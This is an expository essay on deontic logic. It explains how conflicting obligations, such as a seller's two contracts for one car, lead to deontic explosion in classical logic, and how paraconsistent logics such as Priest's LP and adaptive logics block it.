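# Choosing an action while accepting contradictory norms

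## Duties that conflict, and why classical logic cannot hold them

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. Leibniz treated the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited as analogous to the necessary, the possible and the impossible. The symbolic systems developed after G. H. von Wright's work in the early 1950s kept this analogy, as Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara recount in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2013). Those systems have trouble with the common situation in which a person has two duties and can meet only one.

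A seller owns one car. On Monday she signs two contracts at the same price, one to deliver the car to Ann on Friday and the other to deliver it to Ben on Friday. She has also promised to return a borrowed tool by Friday to Cal, who has no part in either sale. The two sales adapt a passing remark by the philosopher Graham Priest, in *In Contradiction* (1987), about someone who sells the same car twice. The promise to Cal is added here.

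The seller may well be at fault. Terrance McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for predicaments that arise through no fault of the person facing them. His example of the other kind is a person who knowingly makes two conflicting promises. But fault doesn't affect the logic, which starts from the two duties, however they arose. The duties would also conflict if the seller were innocent, for example if her agent had signed with Ben while she was signing with Ann and neither knew of the other's deal.

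### What conflicts with what

A norm is a principle, law or promise that makes an act required, forbidden or permitted. The seller's contract with Ann is a norm, and so is the legal rule that makes contracts binding.

The letter *a* stands for the statement that the seller delivers the car to Ann on Friday, *b* for the statement that she delivers it to Ben, and *c* for the statement that she returns Cal's tool. The operator O expresses obligation, so O*a* means "it ought to be that *a*". The symbol ¬ means "not", so O¬*a* means that she ought not to deliver the car to Ann, and delivery to Ann is therefore forbidden. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so she may do *a* when ¬O¬*a* holds. For example, if no norm forbids her to wash the car on Thursday, she may wash it then.

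A conflict of obligations consists of two obligations that cannot both be met. It comes in two forms.

In a **conflict between rival acts**, O*a* and O*b* both hold, but *a* and *b* are different acts that the agent cannot combine. The seller with two contracts faces this conflict. So does Ada, a character in Lou Goble's chapter in the handbook of Gabbay and colleagues, who has promised to take her son to the circus at the hour when her committee needs her at a meeting. Rival acts can leave open a third option, which is to do neither. For example, Ada could stay in bed, and the seller could keep her car.

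In a **direct conflict**, O*a* and O¬*a* both hold. Suppose Ben distrusts Ann and has the seller sign a clause that Ann must not get the car. Now the seller has no third option, because on Friday Ann either gets the car or does not.

A **contradiction about an obligation** is stronger, since it asserts both O*a* and ¬O*a*. Suppose one statute makes every signed sale binding, another makes sales signed on a public holiday non-binding, and Monday was a holiday. Read literally, the law implies both that the seller ought to deliver to Ann and that it is not the case that she ought to.

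An agent who is subject to both O*a* and O¬*a* will violate one of them, but the description is consistent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* notes, the contradictory of O*a* is ¬O*a*, not O¬*a*. Similarly, a man can promise to come and also promise not to come, though he will break one of the promises. He cannot, on any ordinary view, both have promised to come and not have promised to come. Priest accepts this distinction but believes that badly drafted laws can produce true contradictions, in which O*a* and ¬O*a* both hold. Daniela Gueiros Dias's *Inconsistencies in Law* likewise divides legal inconsistencies into contradictions and conflicts.

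### Four principles of standard deontic logic

If conflicts are consistent taken by themselves, the difficulty must come from what deontic logic adds to them. Four principles do the work.

1. **Aggregation.** O*a* and O*b* together give O(*a* and *b*). If the seller ought to deliver the car to Ann and ought to return Cal's tool, she ought to do both.
2. **Inheritance.** If *a* entails *b*, then O*a* gives O*b*. If she ought to hand over the car with its keys, she ought to hand over the keys.
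3. **What is obligatory is permitted.** O*a* gives ¬O¬*a*. If she ought to deliver, she may deliver.
4. **"Ought" implies "can".** O*a* gives the possibility of *a*. If the car has burned to ashes, she no longer has a duty to deliver it.

McConnell gives two reasons for accepting aggregation, the principle that a person who ought to do each of several things ought to do them all. The principle seems natural, and the same pattern holds for necessity, on which logicians modelled obligation.

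The seller has only one car, so if Ben gets it, Ann does not. This makes ¬*a* a consequence of *b*, so by inheritance O*b* implies O¬*a*. The conflict between rival acts thus becomes a direct conflict, even without any special clause in Ben's contract. The *Moral Dilemmas* entry cautions that the entailment from *b* to ¬*a* has to rest on physical necessity, with the facts about the car held fixed, because no law of logic stops a car from going to two people at once.

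Under the four principles, the seller's situation leads to a contradiction in two ways. First, aggregation implies that she ought to deliver to both buyers. Since "ought" implies "can", it follows that she can, but in fact she cannot. Second, inheritance gives O¬*a*, while the rule that the obligatory is permitted lets us derive ¬O¬*a* from O*a*. A classical logician who meets a contradiction rejects one of the assumptions behind it. McConnell rejects the assumption that both duties bind. He holds that one of them gives way, perhaps without the agent knowing it.

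That position is respectable, but it is hard to accept for someone who holds two signed contracts on identical terms. The alternative is to keep both duties and give up a principle. E. J. Lemmon did this in 1962 by giving up "ought implies can". Anyone who does so while keeping aggregation and inheritance must also give up the rule that the obligatory is permitted, since either rule can then replace the other. The seller's two duties no longer contradict each other, but they have a worse consequence, because aggregation and inheritance now make every action obligatory.

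### Deontic explosion

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, a rule known as explosion. To see why, suppose *a* and ¬*a* are both true, and let *s* be any statement. Because *a* is true, "*a* or *s*" is also true. But ¬*a* rules out *a*, so *s* must be true.

For *s*, take Priest's own grisly example, that the seller shoots both buyers. One derivation of O*s* passes through an obligation to do the impossible:

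1. O*a* (the contract with Ann)
2. O¬*a* (the contract with Ben, by inheritance)
3. O(*a* and ¬*a*) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. "*a* and ¬*a*" entails *s* (explosion)
5. O*s* (from 3 and 4, by inheritance)

Another passes through a contradiction about an obligation:

1. O*a* (the contract with Ann)
2. O¬*a* (the contract with Ben, by inheritance)
3. ¬O*a* (from 2: if she ought to withhold the car from Ann, she may withhold it, so it is not the case that she ought to deliver it)
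4. O*a* and ¬O*a* (from 1 and 3)
5. O*s* (from 4, by explosion)

Either way, the seller ought to shoot Ann and Ben. The same reasoning works whatever *s* stands for, so she also ought to refrain from shooting them, and she ought both to return Cal's tool and to keep it. One conflict of obligations thus makes every act obligatory, which is called deontic explosion. Since an act is forbidden when its omission is obligatory, every act is also forbidden. The result is most unfair to Cal, because the seller's duty to return the tool was never in dispute, but it now has no more weight than a supposed duty to throw the tool away.

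The two derivations rely on different principles, so neither simple repair blocks both. Lemmon's repair removes line 3 of the derivation through O*a* and ¬O*a*, but leaves the one through O(*a* and ¬*a*) intact. Giving up aggregation alone blocks the second derivation but not the first. The consequences also differ, since O(*a* and ¬*a*) yields only further obligations, whereas O*a* and ¬O*a* together yield every statement, including those unrelated to obligation.

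The usual semantics of deontic logic leads to the same result. It counts O*a* as true when *a* holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which people do all that they ought. No classical world contains both *a* and ¬*a*, so O*a* and O¬*a* can both be true only if there are no ideal worlds. Every statement then holds in all ideal worlds, since there are none to provide an exception, and so everything is obligatory. Priest calls this outcome absurd. Goble's test for any logic that admits conflicts is that it must both count them as consistent and keep them from making everything obligatory.

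### How a paraconsistent logic stops it

A paraconsistent logic is one in which explosion fails. Classical logic assumes that every statement is true or false and that none is both. Priest's paraconsistent logic, the Logic of Paradox (LP), drops only the second assumption, so a statement can be true only (T), false only (F), or both true and false (TF).

The usual rules for "not", "and" and "or" still apply. A negation is true when the negated statement is false, and false when that statement is true. A conjunction is true when both parts are true, and false when at least one part is false. A disjunction is true when at least one part is true, and false when both are false. These rules give the following table for the three values.

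| *p* | *q* | not *p* | *p* and *q* | *p* or *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T |
| T | TF | F | TF | T |
| T | F | F | F | T |
| TF | T | TF | TF | T |
| TF | TF | TF | TF | TF |
| TF | F | TF | F | TF |
| F | T | T | F | T |
| F | TF | T | F | TF |
| F | F | T | F | F |

An argument is valid in LP when every assignment of values that makes all the premises at least true (T or TF) also makes the conclusion at least true. If *p* is TF and *q* is F, then "not *p*" is TF, and so is "*p* and not *p*". Explosion, the inference from "*p* and not *p*" to *q*, is therefore invalid, because its premise is at least true and its conclusion is only false.

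The same assignment shows which step in the argument for explosion fails. "*p* or *q*" is true because *p* is, and "not *p*" is also true. But *q* does not follow, because *p* can be both true and false in LP. Losing this inference, which logicians call disjunctive syllogism, is a real drawback of LP because people use it all the time.

Priest reads O*a* as meaning that *a* would be the case if all existing obligations were fulfilled, which helps show the effect on the derivation through O(*a* and ¬*a*). In a description of that state of affairs for the seller, the car goes to Ann and does not go to Ann, so *a* is TF, and *b* is TF for the same reason. Cal has his tool, so *c* is T. Nobody has shot anybody, so *s* is F. The obligatory statements are then exactly those that are at least true in the description.

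On this count O*a*, O¬*a* and O*c* all hold. Aggregation holds because, by the table, a conjunction is at least true whenever both its parts are. Inheritance holds because a valid LP argument never leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is false only. So line 3, O(*a* and ¬*a*), also holds. O*s* does not hold, and the derivation fails only at line 4, where it appeals to explosion.

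The derivation through O*a* and ¬O*a* needs separate treatment because its contradiction lies outside the operator. In the table, O*a* is a single statement with its own value, not one computed from the value of *a*. Priest determines that value using two collections, the statements it is true to call obligatory and those it is false to call obligatory, and he lets them overlap. If *a* is in both collections and *s* is only in the second, then O*a* is TF, "O*a* and ¬O*a*" is TF, and O*s* is F, so line 4 is at least true and line 5 is not.

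So in LP, the contradiction would not entail every statement even if line 3 were correct. Priest thinks line 3 is incorrect, since he sees no reason to turn every conflict into a contradiction.

The obligation O(*a* and ¬*a*) still follows, although nobody can fulfil it. Priest accepts this result and rejects "ought implies can". Other logicians weaken aggregation or inheritance instead, so LP is one of several ways to handle conflicting duties.

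### Using the logic without believing the contradictions

Dialetheism is the view that some contradictions are true. Priest holds it, and he built LP partly to make it coherent. Dialetheists need a paraconsistent logic because, if they kept explosion, they would have to believe everything. But someone can use LP without being a dialetheist, because rejecting explosion does not require believing that any contradiction is true.

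The current revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) describes four grades of commitment to paraconsistency, taken from J. C. Beall and Greg Restall. The mildest only denies that a contradiction entails everything. The second adds that some inconsistent theories are worth studying, the third that some of them could be true, and the fourth that some are true. Most people who work on paraconsistent logic stay near the mild end. Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues have given it an explicitly anti-dialetheic reading, on which contradictions can occur in evidence and belief but not in the world.

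LP is also less radical than its reputation suggests. It keeps every logical truth of classical propositional logic, including "not both *p* and not *p*". When *p* is TF, that statement is also TF, so it still counts as true. Every contradiction is therefore false in LP but, unusually, some may also be true.

The seller's lawyer therefore need not believe that any contradiction is true. He treats her papers like a database with a faulty entry, from which he must still draw sensible conclusions. He reads "at least true" as "the papers support it". He does not assert a contradiction when he writes O*a* and O¬*a*, nor does he expect the car to be both in Ann's drive and out of it. He needs paraconsistency only to stop conflicting duties about the car from implying a duty to shoot the buyers or to keep Cal's tool.

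He can now tell the seller to return the tool. He can also tell her that she ought to deliver the car to Ann, that she ought to deliver it to Ben, and that her papers give her no duty to shoot either of them. But this doesn't tell her which delivery to make. The *Moral Dilemmas* entry describes a theory that recommends incompatible acts as not "uniquely action-guiding". Goble maps the logics of conflict in detail but expressly sets aside how an agent should decide when no duty takes priority. The seller still has to decide, because she has only one car and on Friday she will deliver it to Ann, deliver it to Ben, or leave it where it is.

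## Whether a conflict of duties is a contradiction

The seller's lawyer can write down O*a* and O¬*a* without believing a contradiction. Some philosophers would say he should believe one, because they think two binding duties that nobody can meet together already make a contradiction true. Others deny that even a badly drafted constitution can make a contradiction true. Priest takes a middle position, treating conflicting contracts as consistent and some conflicting laws as contradictory.

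### The default test

Suppose a man contracts with one party to be at a certain place at a certain time, and with another party not to be there at that time. Priest argues that both contracts bind him, because whichever one he breaks, the party he made it with can sue, and the court will find him in breach and award damages. Having promised someone else the opposite is no defence. Under what Priest calls the default test, a person has a legal obligation to do something if the competent court, and in the last resort the highest court of appeal, would hold that person in default for not doing it.

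By this test the seller has both duties, because if either Ann or Ben gets the car, the other sues and wins. Priest adds that the same person could hold both contracts, so the conflict does not depend on owing different things to different people.

The test depends on whether the seller is found in default, not on whether she pays. A court orders her to pay damages because she broke her contract, so paying is not an alternative way of performing it. This is the reply to a sceptic who might say that her real duty to each buyer is to deliver or pay, and that she can therefore satisfy both.

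Suppose a contract requires a builder to do something if one event occurs and not to do it if another occurs, and both unexpectedly occur. A court may rule that this has frustrated the contract and cancelled his duties, but judges do not always rule this way. Before 1863 they had no such doctrine and followed *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), under which a tenant who had promised to repair a house had to repair it even if lightning had burnt it down.

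People can also have conflicting obligations through no fault of their own. Thomas Aquinas thought that people acquire inconsistent obligations only through some earlier wrong they have done. In Priest's counterexample, one statute requires car owners to change their registration plates on 1 January and another forbids work on Sundays. When 1 January falls on a Sunday, about every seven years, even an owner who has always obeyed the law has to break one of them.

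### Jan at the polling booth

All these cases have the form O*a* and O¬*a*. Priest looks for a contradiction in laws about who has a right. He invents his examples because a historical case would lead to argument about how to read the statute.

A country's constitution contains two clauses on parliamentary elections. One denies the vote to all women, and the other grants it to all property holders. At first women cannot own property, so no one falls under both clauses. Then the common law changes to allow it, and a woman named Jan, who owns property, goes to a polling booth to vote. The constitution now both grants her the right to vote as a property holder and denies it to her as a woman.

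Let *v* stand for "Jan votes". The clause on women forbids her to vote (O¬*v*), and the property clause permits her to vote (¬O¬*v*). The second formula negates the first, so Jan's case is a contradiction about whether she is obliged not to vote.

Priest's other example is a traffic law. When two cars reach an unmarked junction together, a woman has priority over a man, and an older driver has priority over a younger one. The legislator added the rule about age because the rule about sex doesn't help when two men meet, but he forgot to say which rule comes first. The rules conflict only when a woman meets an older man. If Ms Y, aged 30, meets Mr X, aged 40, she has priority by sex and he has it by age. If he has priority then she does not, so Ms Y both has priority and lacks it. The law could still work for years in a country where few young women drive. Priest also points out that nobody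 would infer from this contradiction that the law is consistent, although explosion permits that inference.

One way to resist the argument is to deny that statements about rights are true or false. "Jan has the right to vote" might be a disguised command, "Do not stop Jan voting!" Priest replies that we can say "John believes that Jan has the right to vote", but putting the command after "John believes that" gives nonsense. He adds that statements about rights have clear conditions of correct use. For example, he could vote in Australian federal elections and his son could not.

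More plausibly, one of the clauses contains an unwritten exception. Legislation outranks case law, a later law overrides an earlier one, and a preamble may show that the legislators never had people like Jan in mind. Priest accepts that conflicts can be resolved in these ways, but his opponent has to show that in every case at least one of them works. The two clauses may have the same rank and date, with no recoverable intention behind them. Priest thinks it is mystification to insist that one of the clauses still has a hidden exception when nothing in the law shows which. A judge who then decides Jan's case makes new law, but this does not change what the law was when she arrived.

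The last resort is a blanket exception, under which no law applies if it is inconsistent with the rest. Priest objects that no general procedure can test a body of law for consistency, so nobody could reliably tell what the law was. Worse, a code with an undiscovered inconsistency would contain no law at all, though the courts would go on applying it. This reply seems less convincing than his others, because a narrower exception could suspend only the clashing clauses, and only in the case where they clash. But Jan would then have neither a right to vote nor a prohibition against it, which is odd when two clauses of the constitution cover her case.

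### Why Priest does not turn every conflict into a contradiction

Priest would not have needed these examples if O¬*a* always implied ¬O*a*, because every direct conflict would then be a contradiction about an obligation. This principle is a form of the rule that what is obligatory is permitted.

He rejects it for two reasons. First, its usual justification is that nobody can have inconsistent obligations, and the default test shows that people can. In a paraconsistent logic, the principle leaves O*a* and O¬*a* in place and only adds ¬O*a*, so it does not even rule such obligations out. Second, a dialetheist accepts contradictions where something supports them but should not multiply them beyond necessity, and here only the principle itself supports the extra contradiction.

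Court practice also seems to favour him. If the seller's duty to withhold the car from Ann also removed her duty to deliver it, she could defend herself by saying that she both had and did not have an obligation to deliver it. A court would reject this defence and award damages on Ann's contract, just as it would if Ben were not involved. Jan's case is different because the constitution contains a text for each side of the contradiction.

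### Bohse's argument from moral dilemmas

Morality has no courts, so it has no default test. Priest believes some moral conflicts cannot be resolved, but he says moral contradictions would be a further step and offers no interesting example of one. Helen Bohse takes that step in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas* (2005), arguing that moral dilemmas are themselves true contradictions.

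Her example, which Eugênia Ribeiro Teles (2019), in *Uma possível solução para o problema da existência dos dilemas morais*, retells, is a surgeon whose patients are conjoined twins with a single heart. Either twin could grow up healthy. The heart can support only one of them, and both will soon die if they stay joined. The surgeon has no reason to prefer either, since the same principle of preserving life applies to both. With *x* for "the surgeon saves one twin" and *y* for "the surgeon saves the other", the argument in Teles's reconstruction uses aggregation and "ought implies can" just as they applied to the seller. Slightly shortened, it runs:

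1. O*x* (premise)
2. O*y* (premise)
3. The surgeon cannot do both *x* and *y* (premise)
4. If O(*x* and *y*), then he can do both ("ought" implies "can")
5. If O*x* and O*y*, then O(*x* and *y*) (aggregation)
6. O(*x* and *y*) (from 1, 2 and 5)
7. ¬O(*x* and *y*) (from 3 and 4)
8. O(*x* and *y*) and ¬O(*x* and *y*) (from 6 and 7)

Most philosophers take line 8 as proof that some premise is false. McConnell drops a duty, Lemmon drops "ought implies can", and Bernard Williams drops aggregation. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Mathieu Beirlaen thinks Williams's solution is too crude. Beirlaen would keep aggregation but make its use conditional on "ought implies can".

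Bohse keeps all five premises. She holds that the deontic principles and our judgements about dilemmas both depend on intuitions that form the basis of morality, so rejecting either would undermine morality. She therefore accepts that the contradiction is true as well as false, and gives up explosion. Explosion has little intuitive support here, since, as Teles remarks, nobody thinks a moral dilemma implies that the sky is pink.

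The contradiction in line 8 concerns only the combined duty to save both twins. The argument contains no denial that the surgeon ought to save the one twin, or that he ought to save the other. To derive ¬O*x*, Bohse would need something like the principle that Priest rejects.

Priest would also stop the argument at line 4. He considers someone who contracts to square the circle, believing that the proof of its impossibility is mistaken. The contractor fails, and Priest thinks a court would hold him in default. Similarly, a man who loses his job and cannot repay a loan deserves pity rather than blame, but he still owes the money. If these examples are right, the surgeon can have a duty to save both twins even though he cannot fulfil it, and there is no contradiction.

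Bohse's appeal to intuition is also less secure than it looks, because it requires people to have two reactions at once, and it is doubtful that many do. One is that the surgeon ought to save both twins, which is apparently an exception to "ought implies can". The other is that he has no such duty because nobody could carry it out, and this is apparently an exception to aggregation.

The argument also faces a technical difficulty in LP. If "if *p*, then *q*" is read as "not *p* or *q*", the steps to lines 6 and 7 are invalid, for the same reason that disjunctive syllogism fails. A classical logician can still use the argument against people who believe in dilemmas, but someone who wants to assert line 8 needs a stronger conditional. Priest uses one, but "ought implies can" and aggregation must then hold when stated with that conditional.

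Teles argues more directly that the surgeon both preserves a life and does not preserve a life. The argument fails because he saves one child and does not save a different one. Similarly, a man who keeps one promise and breaks another has not contradicted himself. In her earlier thesis, *Uma abordagem paraconsistente para o problema da consistência nos dilemas morais* (2013), Teles reports a better account from Ruth Barcan Marcus, that a set of principles can be consistent even when circumstances bring them into conflict. If there were two hearts, the surgeon could save both children.

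### Acts that are obligatory and impossible

Like Bohse, Zach Weber defends the idea. His paper *On Paraconsistent Ethics* (2007) holds that some ethical dilemmas are "veridical contradictions". He calls an act hypererogatory if it is both obligatory and impossible. The word is modelled on "supererogatory", which describes acts that are good but not required, such as buying an ice cream for a stranger.

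One example in Martin Vacek's *Moral Dilemmas Reconsidered* (2024) concerns a head of government who lies and rigs elections. The opposition must remove him, but it will lose if it campaigns honestly. If it cheats and wins, it has only replaced him with another cheat, and if it cheats and loses, it has given up its principles for nothing. Vacek concludes that the opposition ought to cheat and ought not to cheat, and so has a duty to do the impossible. He calls this a contradiction.

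"They cheat and they do not cheat" is a contradiction, but "they ought to cheat and not to cheat" is not, because an obligation to do something impossible, such as a contract to square the circle, is not itself a contradiction. To reach a contradiction outside the "ought" operator, Vacek still needs "ought implies can", as Bohse does.

Teles reports that Weber keeps the principle that "ought" implies "can", while also holding that hypererogatory acts are cases of "ought" without "can". A classical logician would call a principle with a counterexample false, but a dialetheist can regard it as both true and false. However, if the surgeon ought to save both twins, and "ought" implies "can", then he can save both, although by hypothesis he cannot. Bohse's premises also lead to this contradiction about the surgeon's abilities. It is much harder to believe than a contradiction about duties, because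 people make laws and promises, sometimes badly, whereas whether one heart can keep two children alive is a medical question.

In a later interview with Richard Marshall, Weber still defends true contradictions, chiefly because of paradoxes about truth and sets. But he saw no way forward in paraconsistent ethics, so he has not returned to it. Once one admits that the surgeon should save both babies and cannot, he asks, "okay, but then what?" He still claims that the approach describes a tragic choice honestly. The surgeon may not conclude that he is now free to do anything he likes, or that some hidden consistent answer makes the situation less tragic than it appears. Both points seem right, but neither requires a true contradiction. It is enough that O*x* and O*y* both hold and that explosion does not.

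Vacek tries to explain where contradictory duties would come from. He begins with David Lewis's view that the laws of nature are the generalisations in the simplest and most informative true account of the facts. Vacek suggests that the laws of logic organise a community's practice of inference in the same way, and that moral laws organise its moral practice. Since one world can contain communities with different practices, it can contain incompatible moral laws. He concludes that if dilemmas come from moral rules, and these rules belong to competing systems, then hypererogatory obligations are inconsistent. He describes the project as preliminary.

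The existence of more than one system of norms seems to count against Vacek. Priest notes that if Australian law requires one thing and British law another, it does not follow that either requires both. Similarly, if one community's morality requires cheating and another's forbids it, the two duties have different sources and do not contradict each other. Vacek needs a single system whose own rules conflict, as the clauses of Jan's constitution do.

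### The view that only "the law says" is doubled

Even Jan's constitution may not produce a glut, a statement that is both true and false. J. C. Beall (2017), in *Do Inconsistent Laws Deliver Gluts?*, disputes Priest's argument from law. Beall accepts gluts elsewhere, but he does not think that contradictions in the law hold outside the legal system.

In *True contradictions and conflicts in the Talmud*, Owen Hulatt and Lucas Oro Hershtein reach a similar view about Talmudic rulings that appear to contradict each other. They reject the explanation that these rulings are gluts. In their view, the rulings stand under an operator, unlike ordinary statements, so the conflict between them is real but is not a contradiction. They illustrate the idea with the late work of the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen.

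In Jan's case the operator would be "the law says that". The law says that she has the right to vote, and the law says that she does not. Both reports are true and consistent with each other. Similarly, a newspaper can announce a politician's death on one page and deny it on another. It does not follow that he is both dead and alive, or that the paper never announced his death.

Priest could reply that a legislature can create a right by enacting it, even though it cannot make π equal to 3. There is nothing more to a legal right than valid law, so if a valid law provides that Jan has the right to vote, she has it. He finds the rules of games an even clearer case. If the International Chess Federation let rooks move like bishops after move 100, but forgot to amend the rule that keeps them on ranks and files, it is hard to see what except the rules could make the diagonal move legal or illegal.

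But this reply shows only that a clause can create a right. Priest also needs a clause to be able to make it true that somebody lacks one. If having a legal right means that some valid clause grants it, then Jan has the right, and the clause on women cannot change that, although it may forbid her to use it. But if a clause can remove a right as effectively as another can create it, then Jan also lacks the right, and the contradiction is true. Lawyers rely on exclusions when they say who may not vote, which gives Priest some support, but his examples do not settle the matter.

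Anyone who prefers the operator still needs a paraconsistent logic, as the seller's lawyer did. Without one, the law would imply that Jan ought to shoot the polling officer.

### What the agent can do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person in a moral dilemma as seemingly "condemned to moral failure". That description fits the seller's position under Ben's clause against Ann, where she has a duty to do *a* and a duty not to do it (O*a* and O¬*a*). She can learn this in advance by applying the default test. Priest admits that dialetheism doesn't help her decide which duty to meet.

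Under O*a* and ¬O*a*, the agent can avoid a violation by doing *a*. If Jan goes home, she violates nothing, since the property clause gives her a right to vote and not a duty. If she votes, her act is hard to classify. For a dialetheist, she both breaches a duty and does not. On the operator view, she disobeys one clause and exercises a right under another. The default test gives no way to choose between these descriptions beforehand, because it depends on what a court would hold, and the court has no legal ground for holding either.

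Going home is therefore safe, but Jan loses her vote by doing it. If every woman in her position went home, the property clause would be useless to them all. Each driver at the junction can also safely give way, because priority entitles a driver to go first without requiring it. If both do so, however, nobody moves, and they crash if both go first.

Suppose the polling officer has a duty to admit everyone who has the right to vote and to turn away everyone who lacks it. If Jan both has the right and lacks it, he ought to admit her and ought not to. Whether he admits her or turns her away, he violates a duty, and he faces the same kind of conflict as the seller.

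## Which obligations still follow once explosion is blocked

Logics that block explosion differ in which ordinary inferences they lose along with it. The seller's lawyer needs such inferences to work out duties that have nothing to do with the car, such as what she owes Cal. A logic in which nothing followed from anything would keep her conflict from spreading, but he couldn't use it to infer any of these duties.

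### What Priest's O describes

Two collections of statements fix the value of O*a*. Priest's extension contains the statements that it is true to call obligatory, and his anti-extension contains those that it is false to call obligatory. A statement may belong to both, but it must belong to at least one. Inheritance and aggregation hold because the extension contains whatever any of its members entails and the conjunction of any two members. The same two rules apply in reverse to the anti-extension. For example, if it is false that the seller ought to hand over the keys, it is also false that she ought to hand over the car with its keys.

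An act is forbidden when its negation is in the extension, and permitted when its negation is in the anti-extension. Both *a* and ¬*a* are in the seller's extension, so delivery to Ann is both obligatory and forbidden. It does not follow that delivery is also permitted, because Priest rejects the rule that what is obligatory is permitted, and nothing in the seller's papers puts ¬*a* in the anti-extension.

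O*a* means that *a* would be the case if everyone met all existing obligations. Priest warns against reading it simply as "it is obligatory that *a*", because obligations belong to agents, and it hardly makes sense to say that it is obligatory that the sun is shining. In most deontic logics, including Priest's, O can also hold of a logical truth such as "John robs the bank or he does not", but it is doubtful that John has a duty to do one or the other. An obligation in the ordinary sense is O applied to a statement that some person brings something about.

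On this reading, O describes a state in which the seller has done everything she ought to do. She cannot reach that state, because it requires delivering the car to both Ann and Ben. Each of her real options departs from the description, and the semantics does not measure how far. If she delivers to Ann, *a* holds and *b* does not. If she drives the car into a river with Cal's tool in the boot, she departs from the description on every point, but O does not rank this below delivering to Ann.

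### Why "ought" does not imply "can"

Both rules for the extension have critics. The usual objection to inheritance is that it seems to make some crimes obligatory. Suppose Granny ought to own up after killing the vicar. Owning up after killing him entails killing him, so by inheritance she ought to kill him. Priest replies that Granny is obliged only to own up, not to bring about both the killing and the owning up.

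Inheritance also implies that if Granny ought to give the vicar tea, she ought to give him tea or poison him. This result, known as Ross's paradox, is harmless on Priest's reading of O. If Granny met her obligations, the vicar would get tea, so it would be true that he got tea or poison, but it does not follow that she may choose between them.

Priest finds it hard to see what a duty to do two things could be, other than a duty to do each. One apparent counterexample to aggregation is a contract to do something by midnight. By 11 p.m. the contractor can no longer do it. At 11.30 he seems to have a duty to do it and a duty to make up for not doing it, though surely not a duty to do both. Priest adopts Richmond Thomason's answer that the contractor has not failed until midnight. His duty to make amends begins only when his duty to perform ends, so he never has both duties at once and aggregation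 cannot combine them.

With aggregation, O*a* and O¬*a* give O(*a* and ¬*a*), so Priest has to deal with "ought implies can". He thinks few philosophers have argued for the principle, though many have appealed to Kant's authority. Kant's argument seems to be that norms would be pointless if people were not free to follow or break them. Priest answers that people can be free in general and still face an isolated norm they cannot fulfil.

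According to R. M. Hare, the question whether someone ought to do a particular thing does not arise if he cannot do it. Priest replies that this shows at most that somebody must believe the person can do it for the question to arise, and such beliefs are often wrong. People also say "ought" when nobody has a decision to make, for example when a court assigns responsibility after the event.

Von Wright treats obligations as commands. He thinks a command expresses the speaker's will that something be done, so nobody can command the impossible. Priest objects that commanding a man only means telling him what he must do, presumably with a penalty if he doesn't. Someone in authority can order him to climb the Eiffel Tower, or even to square the circle, while hoping that he fails and is penalized.

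These replies work well for the "ought" of the default test, which determines who is liable. They are less convincing for the "ought" a person uses in deciding what to do, which is the one Hare had in mind. A seller who knows there is only one car cannot plan to deliver it to both buyers. O(*a* and *b*) therefore means that she will be in default whatever she does, but it does not give her an action she can attempt.

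### The inference that LP loses

Suppose Cal sends the seller two notes about his tool. In one, he asks her to return it by post or by hand. In the other, written after a parcel went missing, he asks her not to use the post. Let *p* mean "she returns it by post" and *h* mean "she returns it by hand". She has the duties O(*p* or *h*) and O¬*p*, and anyone would conclude O*h*.

In the handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, Goble tests deontic logics with an inference taken from John Horty. The premises are that Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and that he ought not to fight in the army. The conclusion is that he ought to perform alternative national service. Goble thinks that a logic of "ought" should account for the apparent validity of this argument.

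In LP, an obligation that *h* does not follow from obligations that "*p* or *h*" and that ¬*p*. Let *p* be both true and false (TF) and *h* only false. Then "*p* or *h*" and ¬*p* are both at least true, but *h* is not, so disjunctive syllogism also fails inside the obligation operator. LP leaves open that, if the seller met all her duties, the tool would be both posted and not posted, although nothing in her papers suggests this.

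A tempting remedy is to add the inference as a special rule for O. Without a restriction, however, the new rule brings back deontic explosion almost at once. With *s* again for "the seller shoots both buyers":

1. O*a* (the contract with Ann)
2. O¬*a* (the contract with Ben, by inheritance)
3. O(*a* or *s*) (from 1, by inheritance)
4. O*s* (from 2 and 3, by the added rule)

Line 3 is an instance of Ross's paradox and is harmless by itself. The step to line 4 has the same form as the step to returning the tool by hand. A rule based only on the form of the premises must therefore allow both conclusions or neither. The two steps differ in that the seller's duties conflict about *a* but not about *p*.

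Priest's stronger conditional does not help here, because Cal's notes contain no conditional. Beirlaen and Straßer (2012), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic*, consider the loss of such inferences a very serious drawback. They regard a logic that tolerates conflicts but loses these inferences as too weak for everyday reasoning about norms.

### Assuming no more conflict than there is

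Priest proposed a general repair in *Minimally Inconsistent LP* (1991). Ordinary LP checks a conclusion against every assignment of values that makes each premise either true or both true and false (TF). The minimally inconsistent version ignores any assignment that treats more simple statements as TF than it has to, meaning that another assignment also satisfies the premises with fewer of those statements as TF and no new ones.

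This logic was for plain statements. To use it for obligations, the lawyer has to apply it to the description of what would hold if the seller met all her duties. That goes beyond Priest's semantics for the obligation operator O, which closes the extension of O only under entailment and aggregation.

The description must satisfy *a*, *b*, "*p* or *h*" and ¬*p*, and the car cannot go to two people, so *a* and *b* must be TF. But *p* need not be TF, so the minimally inconsistent assignments make it only false. Then *h* must be true, so the seller ought to return the tool by hand. The statement *s* can still be false in such an assignment, so she has no duty to shoot anyone.

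Suppose Cal tells her in a third note to use the post after all. Now *p* has to be TF as well and *h* can be false, so it no longer follows that she ought to return the tool by hand. A logic in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion is called nonmonotonic. This can't happen in classical logic or LP, which are both monotonic.

Adaptive logics do something similar, but their proofs show where each assumption is introduced. *An Inconsistency-Adaptive Deontic Logic for Normative Conflicts* (Beirlaen, Straßer and Meheus, 2013) presents one that tolerates O*a* with O¬*a*, and even O*a* with ¬O*a*. The logic applies some rules of standard deontic logic unconditionally, and others unless they rely on a formula that behaves inconsistently given the premises.

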